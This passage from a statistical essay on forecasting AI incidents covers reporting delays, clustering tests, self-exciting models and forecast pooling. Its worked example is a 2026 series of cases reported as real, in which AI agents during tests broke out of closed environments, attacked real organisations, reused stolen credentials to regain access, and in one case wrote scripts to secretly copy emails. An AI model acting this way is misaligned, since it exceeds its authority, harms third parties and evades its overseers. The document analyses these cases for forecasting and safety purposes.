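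Most incidents in the AI Incident Database would not qualify. Of the 346 that Cybernews counted for 2025, 179 involved deepfakes (fake audio, images or video of real people). The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have to qualify as deception or as a catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute either classification.

The EU AI Act covers more companies. Its Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, and sets the reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days described earlier. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the Act's definition of a serious incident, like the OECD's definition of an incident, leaves out near misses.

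Mengesha and colleagues expect no large increase in public incident data from these laws. They point out that neither the Californian nor the New York law requires the reports to be made public. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them. If they are right, the news-based counts will continue much as before, while regulators build up a separate record that outside forecasters can't see.

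Public incident counts could still jump, because companies that must tell a regulator within 15 days may tell the public at the same time, and authorities may publish totals. The car data give an idea of how large the jump could be. California's DMV received 793 collision reports, while the AI Incident Database had 75 car incidents, even though it covered a longer period and more places.

Faster reporting can make incidents appear to increase even if the final number of reports stays the same. In the earlier example, the database had reports of 40% of a month's incidents by the end of the month. Suppose a new deadline raises this share to 80%, and the usual 20 incidents happen. The database then has 16 reports at the end of the month. A forecaster who still divides by 40% will estimate 40 incidents, twice the actual number.

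To measure the new delays, forecasters need both the date of each incident and the date of its report. The European Commission's draft reporting template asks when the incident started, ended and was detected, which would be a good basis if authorities published these dates. Sidhu and colleagues note that the template doesn't define them. The "end", for example, could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

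Incidents that appear in both the old and new records allow a rough conversion between the two counts. Suppose a regulator publishes 60 incidents in the first year of a law, and the news-based database contains ten of them. The new count is six times the old one for the same kind of incident. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 3.6 to 11, so multiplying the older counts by six would add a large error to any trend. For the first few years, forecasters would do better to keep the two records separate and state which one they are forecasting.

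## How can a real cluster of incidents be told from chance or from a burst of disclosure?

A monthly count of incidents can jump because reports arrive faster or journalists take more interest. It can also jump by chance. Random events are unevenly spaced, so even a complete and prompt record would contain some busy months.

### How often chance produces a cluster

If serious incidents occur independently at a constant average rate of one a month, the chance of four or more in a given month is 1.9%. But the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 21%.

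An analyst who doesn't limit the search to calendar months will find even more clusters. Two incidents in late March and two in early April fall within 30 days of each other, although neither month looks unusual. To allow for this, statisticians slide a window of fixed length across the record and note the largest number of events it contains, which is called the scan statistic. With a 30-day window and an average of one incident a month, the scan statistic is four or more in about 43% of years.

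The error is worst when the analyst sees a burst and then picks a window to fit it. For ten days chosen in advance, the chance of four incidents is about one in 2,500. The chance that some ten-day window in the year contains four is about 5%, more than a hundred times as high. Choosing the type of incident after seeing the burst has a similar effect. With five types that each average one incident a month, there is a 68% chance that at least one type has four or more in some calendar month of the year.

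The index of dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, measures how uneven the counts are. For a Poisson process with a constant rate, it is about 1. With only twelve monthly counts, chance alone can produce values from roughly 0.35 to 2.0, so a value of 1.5 could be due to chance. The index also ignores the order of the months, so a year in which incidents rise steadily can have the same index as a year with two isolated spikes.

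The choice of date can matter more than anything else. The index for the self-driving car incidents was close to 1 when they were counted by event date and at least 12 when counted by report date.

### Four causes of a cluster

If chance is an unlikely explanation for a cluster, four others remain. The rate of incidents may have risen, for example because agents have become more capable. Several incidents may share a cause, such as a fault in a product that many companies use. One incident may trigger others, for example if stolen passwords make the next break-in easier. Or one company's disclosure may prompt other companies to search their old records and publish what they find.

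These causes can produce the same monthly count, but they imply different forecasts:

| Cause | Event dates | Disclosure dates | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risen rate | Closer together from some point on | Closer together, after a delay | The higher rate continues |
| Shared cause | Confined to the time when the fault existed | Depend on when someone finds the fault | Incidents stop once the fault is fixed |
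| Triggering | Each soon after another, with a route between them | Similar, after a delay | The burst fades unless each event triggers at least one more |
| Disclosure prompting disclosure | Spread out | Bunched | Disclosures fall once companies have searched their old records |

### When one event raises the chance of the next

A self-exciting process describes triggering mathematically. In its most common form, the rate at time t is

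λ(t) = μ + Σ n × β × exp(−β × (t − tᵢ))

The sum covers every earlier event, and tᵢ is the time of event i. The background rate μ is how often events would happen with nothing to trigger them. Each event immediately adds n × β to the rate, and this increase then decays. The average delay between an event and the events it triggers is 1/β.

The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. If n is below 1, every burst eventually dies out and the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n). If n is above 1, a burst can keep growing.

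Suppose the background rate is 0.5 incidents a month, the branching ratio is 0.5 and the average delay is ten days. The long-run rate is 0.5/(1 − 0.5), or one incident a month, the same as in the earlier example. With time measured in 30-day months, β is 3. Right after an incident that follows a long quiet period, the rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 a month. It falls to 1.05 after ten days and 0.57 after 30 days. If a second incident occurs on the tenth day, the rate jumps to 2.55.

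| | At least one incident in 10 days | At least one incident in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exciting, just after an incident | 38% | 62% |
| Self-exciting, after a long quiet period | 15% | 39% |
| Constant rate of one a month | 28% | 63% |

A forecaster who wrongly assumed a constant rate would predict about the right number of incidents for the month after an incident, but too few for the first ten days of that month. After a long quiet period, the same forecaster would predict far too many.

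Seismologists have used self-exciting models for decades. They have catalogues of thousands of dated earthquakes, and the models forecast the number of aftershocks much better than a constant rate does. The models are far less useful for predicting a large earthquake without foreshocks. Criminologists have fitted similar models to burglaries and attacks, and actuaries have fitted them to data breaches. These models usually fit the data better than a constant rate does.

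If a model in which events trigger one another fits the data better, that doesn't prove the triggering is real. Burglaries also cluster in streets with poor locks, and several data breaches can come from one faulty product. Records of breaches often use the date the company told the public, so some of the apparent triggering may be one announcement prompting another.

With few events, the dates alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a year's record has three incidents, on days 100, 106 and 115. Three models each expect three incidents a year:

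- The first has a constant rate of 0.25 a month.
- A triggering model has a background rate of 0.125 a month, a branching ratio of 0.5 and an average delay of ten days.
- A shared-fault model has the same background rate, plus a fault that is open for one unknown month of the year and adds 1.5 incidents while it lasts.

The three dates are about eight times as probable under triggering as under the constant rate, and about 14 times as probable under the shared fault. So the constant rate looks wrong. But the dates are only 1.7 times as probable under the shared fault as under triggering, and a small change in the assumptions could reverse that. To choose between triggering and a shared fault, an analyst has to find out how the incidents happened.

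### The incidents disclosed from July to September 2026

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a good test because companies published more detail about them than usual. The table lists nine cases that became public within about ten weeks. Three of the developers' announcements named Irregular, a firm that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
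|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three breaches by other Claude models | From April | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini models | May | About 19 September |
| Medicare portal, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | September |
| OpenAI, agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (attacker) |
| UK AI Security Institute, test runs | 25–28 July | 4 August |
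| OpenAI, model in a test by Irregular | Not published | 4 August |
| Meta, model in a test by Irregular | Not published | 5 August |
| OpenAI, training run | 20 September | By 25 September |

Five of the nine cases were disclosed in the three weeks from 16 July to 5 August. At most two are known to have happened within the same three weeks: the break-in at Hugging Face and the test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The nine disclosures span 72 days, while the known events span about eight months.

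Seven of the cases have an event date, if Anthropic's three breaches count as one case in April. Sorted by event date, the monthly counts from January to September are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 1, which gives an index of dispersion of 0.57. Seven events falling at random over nine months would produce counts at least this uneven 96% of the time. Sorted by disclosure date, the same cases give six months with none, followed by 2, 1 and 4. The index is then 2.5, and chance would produce counts at least this uneven only 1.4% of the time.

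This test is biased against chance as an explanation, because the table contains only cases disclosed from July to September. The six empty months are partly a result of that choice, which has the same effect as choosing a time window to fit a burst. Counts by event date may instead understate recent incidents. Some from August and September may still be unknown, so the low count for those months isn't evidence that agents behaved better.

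A news-based count would have exaggerated the burst further. The OECD's monitor has two entries dated 6 August for Meta's case alone. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the model's changes to another company's systems as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the same event as causing no damage.

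Four days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covered the case again, together with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but its summary dates the breaches to between April and July. A forecaster who counted entries by date would have placed these breaches in September.

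### One disclosure led to the next

Three cases in the table became public within ten days of starting: the break-in at Hugging Face, the UK AISI test runs and OpenAI's training run in September. Cases that companies found later usually took months to become public. Google's took about four months, and Anthropic's January incident took more than seven.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company found its first three breaches by searching its own records in response to an incident that OpenAI (2026) had disclosed on 21 July. The search started on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three breaches by 24 July.

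No incident count would have included these breaches without the search. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the three breaches would still have happened, but the public record for 2026 might well have lacked them.

OpenAI's first disclosure led to a second one about its own models within two weeks. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also reached a real website during a test, and OpenAI (2026) reported this on 4 August.

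Meta's case became public a day later. Reuters (2026) reports that Meta, too, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Fortune (2026), the news site The Information reported the story first and Meta then confirmed it, so journalists may have sped up this disclosure.

Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search used AI agents to review the records and missed a set of test runs that included the January incident. The company found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Infosecurity Magazine dates the announcement of the January incident, the fourth, to 9 September.

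OpenAI's search of its own past activity had similar results. By 28 July, OpenAI had found that its agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more in other tests. In its August technical report, it added that on 26 May, agents doing unrelated work had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. An analyst could reasonably count the May event as a tenth case, disclosed three months after it happened.

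These links allow a rough estimate of the branching ratio, which here is the share of disclosures that an earlier disclosure prompted. If earlier disclosures prompted both of Anthropic's announcements, OpenAI's announcement about Irregular, and the announcements by Meta and Google, the ratio is 5/9, or 0.56. But the evidence linking Google to the chain is weaker than the evidence for Anthropic, and Meta might have found its case independently. Counting only Anthropic's two announcements gives 2/9, or 0.22.

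That is still better evidence of triggering than the dates could provide, because it comes from companies' accounts of why they searched. It also applies only to this summer. A developer that has already searched its records has fewer old cases left to disclose, so the ratio should fall over time, but in the standard model it stays constant.

### A shared cause at one testing firm

At least five of the nine cases happened in tests built by Irregular: both Anthropic cases, the Google case, the Meta case and one of OpenAI's. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had noted the connection between three of the developers by 7 August. Willison (2026), who tracks such incidents on his blog, later quoted a report that added Google.

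The developers had told their models to attack simulated companies in a network that was supposed to be closed. A configuration error left some of these tests connected to the internet, and the models attacked real organisations. Because the four developers used the same supplier and were affected by the same error, their incidents aren't four independent signs that AI models have become harder to control.

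How much they shared is disputed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that every disclosure after 30 July concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario where an invented company's name happened to match a real domain. That description fits one of Anthropic's breaches and the case OpenAI disclosed on 4 August.

Irregular's explanation doesn't fit the rest of Anthropic's account. Anthropic describes three breaches in three different scenarios, and only one involved a name that matched a real company's. The explanation also predates the disclosure of Google's case. The open internet connection seems to be the common fault, and the matching name was one of several ways it led to harm.

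Nobody outside Irregular can give a firm total, because the firm did not specify how many incidents there had been, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's first announcement covers one cause, three scenarios, three targeted organisations and six test runs. A forecaster who treats the six runs as independent incidents will expect far too many new ones after the fault is gone.

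The fault also caused harm in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This rarity helps explain how the fault went unnoticed from January to July. Irregular says the problem was fixed before 30 July. None of the dated cases in its tests happened after that, as one would expect if they shared a cause.

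The other incidents had different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which got onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability, from Meta's and Anthropic's models, which had internet access by mistake. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. Treating Irregular's fault as one cause reduces the nine cases to five, which became public over the same ten weeks. Five is still a lot for that period, but much less striking than nine.

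More broadly, the tests in July were all meant to measure how well models could attack computer systems, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit this. Developers and testers will presumably keep running such tests, so this shared condition remains even though Irregular's fault is gone.

### Triggering within an incident

The agents in the Hugging Face case made each other's intrusions more likely by sharing credentials and techniques, and the effect continued after the break-in. According to OpenAI, agents based on a different model found material on 19 July that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems, and used it to regain administrator access.

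OpenAI reports a similar case from the UK AISI tests, in which its GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

UK AISI ran its test 122 times and catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, all in ten of the runs. If the actions had been independent, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. The clustering could mean that one action triggered others, but it could also have arisen because some runs were stuck on a harder obstacle or used a model more likely to break the rules. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

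There is no comparable evidence that one incident triggers another. The UK AISI runs began 12 days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, close enough for a self-exciting model to treat the break-in as a possible trigger. But nobody has described how one could have led to the other, and UK AISI's agents reached the internet in a different way. An analyst would therefore find strong triggering when counting single intrusions but none when counting whole incidents. A forecast of incidents per month should count whole incidents and include triggering only in a separate estimate of how large each incident gets.

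### Had the underlying rate risen?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks reports of AI systems escaping their operators' control. The *Hindustan Times* reports that the centre counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, passing the previous record of 10.5 a day, set in March.

If both figures cover 30 days, the totals are 339 and 315. The difference between two Poisson counts of that size has a standard deviation of about 26, so chance alone could easily explain a gap of 24. The later period also includes the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and nearly everything that followed in the next two weeks, and heavy coverage could have raised the count without any increase in incidents. The earlier surge in February and March is also evidence against a sudden change in July.

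The nine cases don't settle the question either. By event date, there was about one a month from April to June and two in July. But companies found most of them by searching, and they searched some months and some kinds of tests more thoroughly than others. The number of tests has also grown. Anthropic began cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a single set of 40 challenges and has added more over time, so breaches could increase without any one test becoming more dangerous.

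There is better evidence that the worst incidents became more severe. The Claude models in Irregular's tests used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, and needed an internet connection that someone had left open. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and then worked together on the attack. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. It is only one incident, but a count of incidents would not show this change in severity, because each incident adds one to the total however serious it is.

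On balance, the companies' own accounts strongly support two of the four causes. A shared fault produced most of the breaches at AI developers, and one disclosure caused several of the others. Triggering made single incidents larger. The rate of incidents may also have risen, but the record would look much the same if it hadn't.

### What could have been forecast in June?

At the end of June 2026, the public knew of no case in which a leading developer's model had broken into another organisation, though there had been milder warnings. In December 2025, for example, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported that its agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

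The gamma-Poisson method can give a forecast even from a record with no known cases. If we count from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, 11 months passed without a known break-in. With the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior, the chance of at least one break-in during the next three months is 11%, and the chance of three or more is 0.3%. The 11% forecast has a Brier score of 0.79, because the attack on Hugging Face followed within two weeks.

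But the true record held three incidents. Anthropic's models had broken into organisations in January and again from April, and Google's had done so in May. Nobody had published these cases, and Anthropic didn't yet know about its own. With three incidents in 11 months, the same method gives a 57% chance of another within three months, for a Brier score of 0.18. Most of the error in the public forecast came from the missing incidents rather than from the formula.

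Some people at OpenAI had more information. An agent tried and failed to reach the internet from a training run on 8 May, and an internal team saw some of the successful attempts later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

The clearest warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity made an internal server unavailable. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began on 8 July. A forecaster who knew of the earlier escapes should have thought another was likely, though not necessarily one that would reach Hugging Face.

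The later disclosures were much easier to forecast than the attack itself. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, anyone could have asked which other developers ran similar tests and kept the records. Those developers included Anthropic, Google and Meta, and all three disclosed a case within about two months. Forecasters therefore had good reason after the announcement to raise their forecast for disclosures sharply, but their forecast for new incidents only a little.

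### Did the run continue?

Two more cases became public in mid-November. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 AI agents began probing the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI for confidential information. The research company Trajectory Labs had given them an impossible task and repeatedly told them not to give up. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The trade site BleepingComputer reported the case on 16 November.

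Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The incident had happened a few weeks earlier, so the disclosure delay was again weeks rather than months. The two November cases might not count under a rule that includes only completed break-ins.

The drop from nine disclosures in the ten weeks to 25 September to two in the nearly ten weeks to 1 December may not reflect a real slowdown. Although two or fewer of the eleven would have come in the second period only about 4% of the time if the rate of disclosure had stayed the same, the first period stands out because it was busy, and some decline is likely after a peak even if nothing has changed. Companies may also have cases from the autumn that they haven't yet found or announced.

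The event dates changed much less. Adding two cases from October or early November to the seven earlier ones with known dates makes nine in 11 months, and no month is known to have had more than two. Including the two undated cases, the average is about one a month. A forecast for December could start from that average instead of the summer's nine disclosures, with some allowance for unreported incidents.

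## Do new models bring more incidents?

A forecast of about one serious incident a month is the same whether or not a developer has just launched a new model. Many people expect more incidents after a launch, which could happen in four ways. The model may have new abilities, such as working on the internet for hours without supervision. More people may use it, so the same fault has more chances to cause harm. Criminals may find new uses for it. Or journalists may pay more attention to AI, so that harms that would have gone unnoticed get into the databases.

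These routes don't necessarily increase every kind of incident. MIT publishes a yearly breakdown of the AI Incident Database, using a language model run by the company Arcola AI to classify each case. From 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the shares involving fraud or deliberate harm rose. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and still be more useful to criminals, but a share can also fall because other kinds of incident have become more common.

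In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents. That fits the idea that new abilities bring new kinds of incident, but the editors acknowledged that the many deepfake scams among their new cases reflected press coverage.

### The rise after ChatGPT

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), by researchers at Fordham University, compares entries in the OECD monitor before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to its abstract, incident reporting increased 4.6-fold, from 12.0 to 95.9 incidents a month. These figures are inconsistent, because 95.9 is about eight times 12.0.

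| | January 2014 to November 2022 | December 2022 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,288 | 2,206 |
| Months | 107 | 23 |
| Incidents per month | 12.0 | 95.9 |

Based on these totals, the monthly rate increased eightfold. The paper doesn't show how the 4.6 was calculated, but the researchers may have divided the lengths of the two periods (107 / 23 = 4.65) instead of the rates.

The totals are doubtful too. The paper gives 892 incidents for 2023 and 198 for the first ten months of 2024. Its total of 2,206 for December 2022 through October 2024 would therefore require 1,116 incidents in December 2022 alone, more than in all of 2023. If the yearly counts and the overall total of 3,494 are right, the rate rose from about 22 a month to about 50, only slightly more than double. The yearly counts also imply a steep fall in 2024, although the paper describes the higher rate as lasting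 through October of that year.

Even with correct totals, comparing the two averages would exaggerate the effect of ChatGPT. The first period goes back to 2014, and the monitor has only 28 incidents for 2015, so the yearly count must have been growing well before the release. Steady growth of 68% a year, with no jump in November 2022, would also make the second average eight times the first. The count grew by an average of 54% a year from 2015 to 2023, though this includes any effect ChatGPT had.

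The subjects of the incidents are another reason for doubt. The researchers sorted the entries into topics by their vocabulary, with at most 375 under ChatGPT and generative AI and at most 502 under deepfakes. Even if all 877 happened after the release, the other incidents would still average 58 a month, nearly five times the earlier rate. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from other subjects, which suggests it was due to more attention to AI in general rather than anything ChatGPT could do. This isn't conclusive, because some chatbot incidents may have been sorted into the large general topic.

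The OECD's figures also suggest that press coverage plays a large role in the rise in incident counts. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that the number of incidents is rising but that their rate relative to all AI-related events in the news is stable, which means the count is growing in step with AI news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that incidents have even fallen as a share of AI news.

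However, the volume of AI news does not measure how much people use AI. Stories about funding rounds and product launches lower incidents' share of the news without reducing harm. A stable share could mean that journalists are finding more of the harms that were already occurring, or that harms and news are both growing because more people use AI.

Repeating the comparison on the monitor's current data cannot settle this. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor switched to language models for classification in November 2024, a month after the Fordham researchers collected their data, and the OECD is relabelling older entries with the new method. The monitor now adds articles to an event for only four days, after which further articles about it are likely to become a separate entry. A launch that keeps an incident in the news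 for weeks could therefore raise the count without any new incident.

### Deepfakes and the tools that came later

Abraham and colleagues, who tested their method on self-driving cars, also applied it to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database between March 2017 and September 2025. They tried to remove the effects of attention and tool availability before looking for a change:

1. **Exposure.** Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes. As a substitute, they counted the stars (public bookmarks) that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight deepfake tools. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months.
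2. **Regression.** They predicted each month's incidents from this index, from Google searches for "deepfake" and from a smooth curve over time:

   log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × searches + log(exposure)

They used a negative binomial model, which allows for overdispersion. To find changepoints, they subtracted the log of the expected count from the log of the actual count and searched the differences for breaks with the PELT algorithm.

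The algorithm placed the main break in March 2022, and the average stayed above its earlier level for the remaining 43 months of the record. The unadjusted count was 6.5 incidents a month in that period, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 before.

The dates don't support Abraham and colleagues' claim that the break coincided with the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two tools that put one person's face on another's body. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes open-source software, lists Roop's GitHub repository as created on 28 May 2023, about 14 months after the break, and FaceFusion's on 17 August 2023, about 17 months after it. Five days later, Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily list of popular code, showed FaceFusion with 941 stars, 448 of them new, as one would expect of a tool that had just come out. The study's own appendix describes Roop as the trigger of a surge in 2023.

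Neither tool can have caused a change in March 2022. The date of the break also depends on the settings. It falls in February 2022 with a shorter half-life for the stars, and in September 2021 in one check with the original half-life. With a more sensitive changepoint setting, the elevated period starts only in January 2023. All of these dates are before Roop. Finding another tool from early 2022 that fits the break would be weak evidence, because an analyst who had already seen the date could probably find one.

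Recorded deepfake incidents increased so much that something surely changed, but the method is badly suited to showing that new tools were responsible. The regression assumes that twice the exposure brings twice the incidents, so if a new tool gains many stars and incidents rise in proportion, the adjustment removes the rise. With the more sensitive setting, the last eight months average 13.2 incidents a month, the highest in the record, but the adjusted level is almost back to the overall average because the tools had gained so many stars.

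Months without incidents are also a problem. They make up more than two-thirds of the record before the break, and because zero has no logarithm, the calculation must replace each zero with another value. The size of the break depends partly on the value chosen.

The important question for forecasters is whether the higher rate will last. Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to the counts and got forecasts for the following year of 2.6 incidents a month if the peak has passed, 8.8 if the rate levels off, and 16.4 if growth continues. Knowing why the rate rose would help forecasters choose between them.

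### How the hypothesis could be tested

An event study compares the number of incidents in a fixed window before and after each release. Suppose one developer's models have 8 incidents in the 30 days before a launch and 12 in the 30 days after it, a ratio of 1.5. If use grew by 25%, the ratio of incidents per use is 1.2. If heavier press coverage also made each incident 20% more likely to be reported, adjusting for that brings the ratio down to 1.0. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for the original ratio runs from 0.6 to 3.7, so chance alone could have produced the increase.

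A Poisson regression makes these adjustments for many releases at once:

log(expected incidents in week t) = a + log(use) + b × attention + c × recent + d × t

Here "recent" is 1 if a release happened in the last 30 days and 0 otherwise, and the last term allows for a steady trend. The rate after a release is exp(c) times the normal rate. Replacing "recent" with a separate term for each two-week period after a release would show whether the effect fades. The analysis must order incidents by the date they happened, not the date they were disclosed.

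Whether to include terms for use and attention depends on the question. A launch brings in users and journalists, and this is part of its effect on next month's incident count. A forecast of that count should therefore leave both terms out, or forecast them too. Judging whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one requires including both.

The larger problem is that releases come too close together to leave many ordinary days for comparison. Nine of the launches listed earlier fall between 23 April and 3 September 2026, and counting 30 days from each covers 104 of the 134 days in that period, or 78%. The other 30 days are in two short stretches, one in June and one in late August, and counting Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June would probably fill the first. With 60-day windows, no comparison days are left.

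It would also take a long time to collect enough incidents. Suppose each launch doubles the incident rate for 30 days. If half of all days fell within such a window, an analyst would need about 70 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, or about 125 if 78% of days did. At one serious incident a month, collecting them would take about six years in the first case and ten in the second, and the baseline would certainly change in the meantime.

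Abraham and colleagues had similar difficulties when they compared deepfake incidents in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other measures. Facebook banned deepfakes five days after two Californian laws took effect, so the windows for the two events are almost the same. The clearest improvement followed a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 (p = 0.002). But the database was recording only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each window should have contained about one. With so few incidents, there is very little evidence that TikTok's change helped, despite the low p-value.

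A better test would compare developers. If incidents involving one company's models rise after it launches a new one, but incidents involving its rivals' models don't, general press attention is a poor explanation. Self-driving cars could provide another check, because a new chatbot shouldn't cause crashes. If reports of self-driving crashes also rise after a chatbot launch, journalists are probably just covering AI more closely.

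Even this comparison is biased. Incidents sometimes delay releases, so companies may launch more often after weeks with few incidents. A return to the normal incident rate would then look like an effect of the launch.

### Incidents before the release

All these tests count from the public release date, which is the wrong starting point for several of the most serious incidents of 2026. Eight of the nine cases disclosed between July and September happened during testing or training. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released on 5 February. An event study would count this incident as happening before the release, which would make the release look safer.

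The opposite error is possible too. The break-in at Hugging Face on 11–13 July came two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, so it would count as following that launch in an event study. But the launch can't have caused it, because the agents were in an OpenAI test environment and the activity had started on 8 July, the day before the release.

In MIT's classification of the AI Incident Database, by contrast, only 2% of reported incidents occurred before deployment, and the share is no more than a few percent in any year. The language model that made the classification agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, so misclassification probably doesn't explain the low share.

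The more likely reason is that the database depends on public reports, and outsiders seldom see inside a developer's test environment. If incidents before deployment were ten times less likely to be recorded than incidents after it, a recorded pre-deployment share of 2% would mean a true share of about 17%. The factor of ten is invented, but a large difference is plausible, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

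About half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and about half are deliberate. Scammers can only use tools they can get. The 2% is therefore a reasonable guide to what the database will record next year, but a poor guide to the risk of another break-in during testing.

The phrase "before deployment" is also ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when UK AISI's tests went wrong in late July. One analyst might classify that case as a deployment incident because the model was public, while another might classify it as a testing incident because no customer was involved. A forecasting question should specify whether the model had been released and the setting it was running in.

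### Which clock to use

The right starting date depends on who can come into contact with the model when the harm happens:

| Kind of incident | Start the clock at |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes from a training run | The start of training with access to tools |
| A model attacks real systems during a test | The start of testing |
| An agent exceeds its authority while working for the developer's staff | The start of internal use |
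| A chatbot harms a user, or a customer's agent does damage | General availability |
| Criminals use a tool for fraud or deepfakes | The date the tool becomes available to them, which may be a leak or an open-source release |

Developers rarely publish the first three dates, so forecasters have to estimate them by working backwards from the expected release. OpenAI announced outside testing of GPT-6 Astra 27 days before its launch, and its internal tests presumably began earlier. Someone who expects a new flagship in two months should therefore raise the forecast for testing incidents now rather than on launch day. The forecast should also include cancelled models, because GPT-6.1 Astra never had a release date but OpenAI still ran it in tests where it could have caused an incident.

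After general availability, the number of users is probably a better guide to incidents than the launch, because many launches replace a model that people were already using and some reach only a few organisations at first. If a new model is likely to increase use by 20%, raising the forecast for harms to users by 20% is a sensible start. Forecasters have to use judgement for any further increase due to new abilities, because neither the ChatGPT study nor the deepfake study provides a usable estimate of their effect.

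## How should several forecasts be combined?

Forecasters usually have several estimates of the same event, which often disagree. In mid-August 2026, for example, the gamma model gave a 62% chance that OpenAI would release Astra by 15 September, while the Polymarket price was 40 cents, which implies a chance of about 40%. Combining such forecasts into one is called pooling. The right combined forecast depends on how much evidence the individual forecasts share.

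### Three rules for one probability

Suppose three people give a model a 30%, 50% and 80% chance of release this month. The mean, which statisticians also call the linear pool, is 53%. The median, or middle value, is 50%. A third rule averages the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The three forecasts have log-odds of −0.85, 0 and 1.39, which average 0.18. Converting this back to a probability gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.18)), or about 54.5%.

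The choice of rule hardly matters here, but it can matter a lot for rare events such as serious incidents:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 80% | 53% | 50% | 54.5% |
| 1%, 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 10% | 6.7% | 10% | 1.1% |

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses the second row and argues for the mean. If one of two experts is right and you have no idea which, the chance of the event is halfway between their forecasts, at 5.5%. The log-odds rule makes more sense if both experts are judging the same evidence with some error, because an error that turns 10% into 1% is about as large in log-odds as one that turns 92% into 50%.

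The last row shows the risk of the log-odds rule. One forecast of 0.01% brings the combined forecast down to 1.1%, even though the other two forecasts are 10%, and a forecast of zero would make the result zero. For harmful incidents, the mean or median seems safer unless the person who gave the 0.01% forecast can explain it.

The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average score of the forecasts in it. For Astra by 15 September, the mean of 62% and 40% is 51%, which scored 0.240, while the two forecasts' scores averaged 0.252. The gamma model alone scored 0.144, but nobody could have known in August that it would do better.

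### Why a pooled forecast can be too cautious

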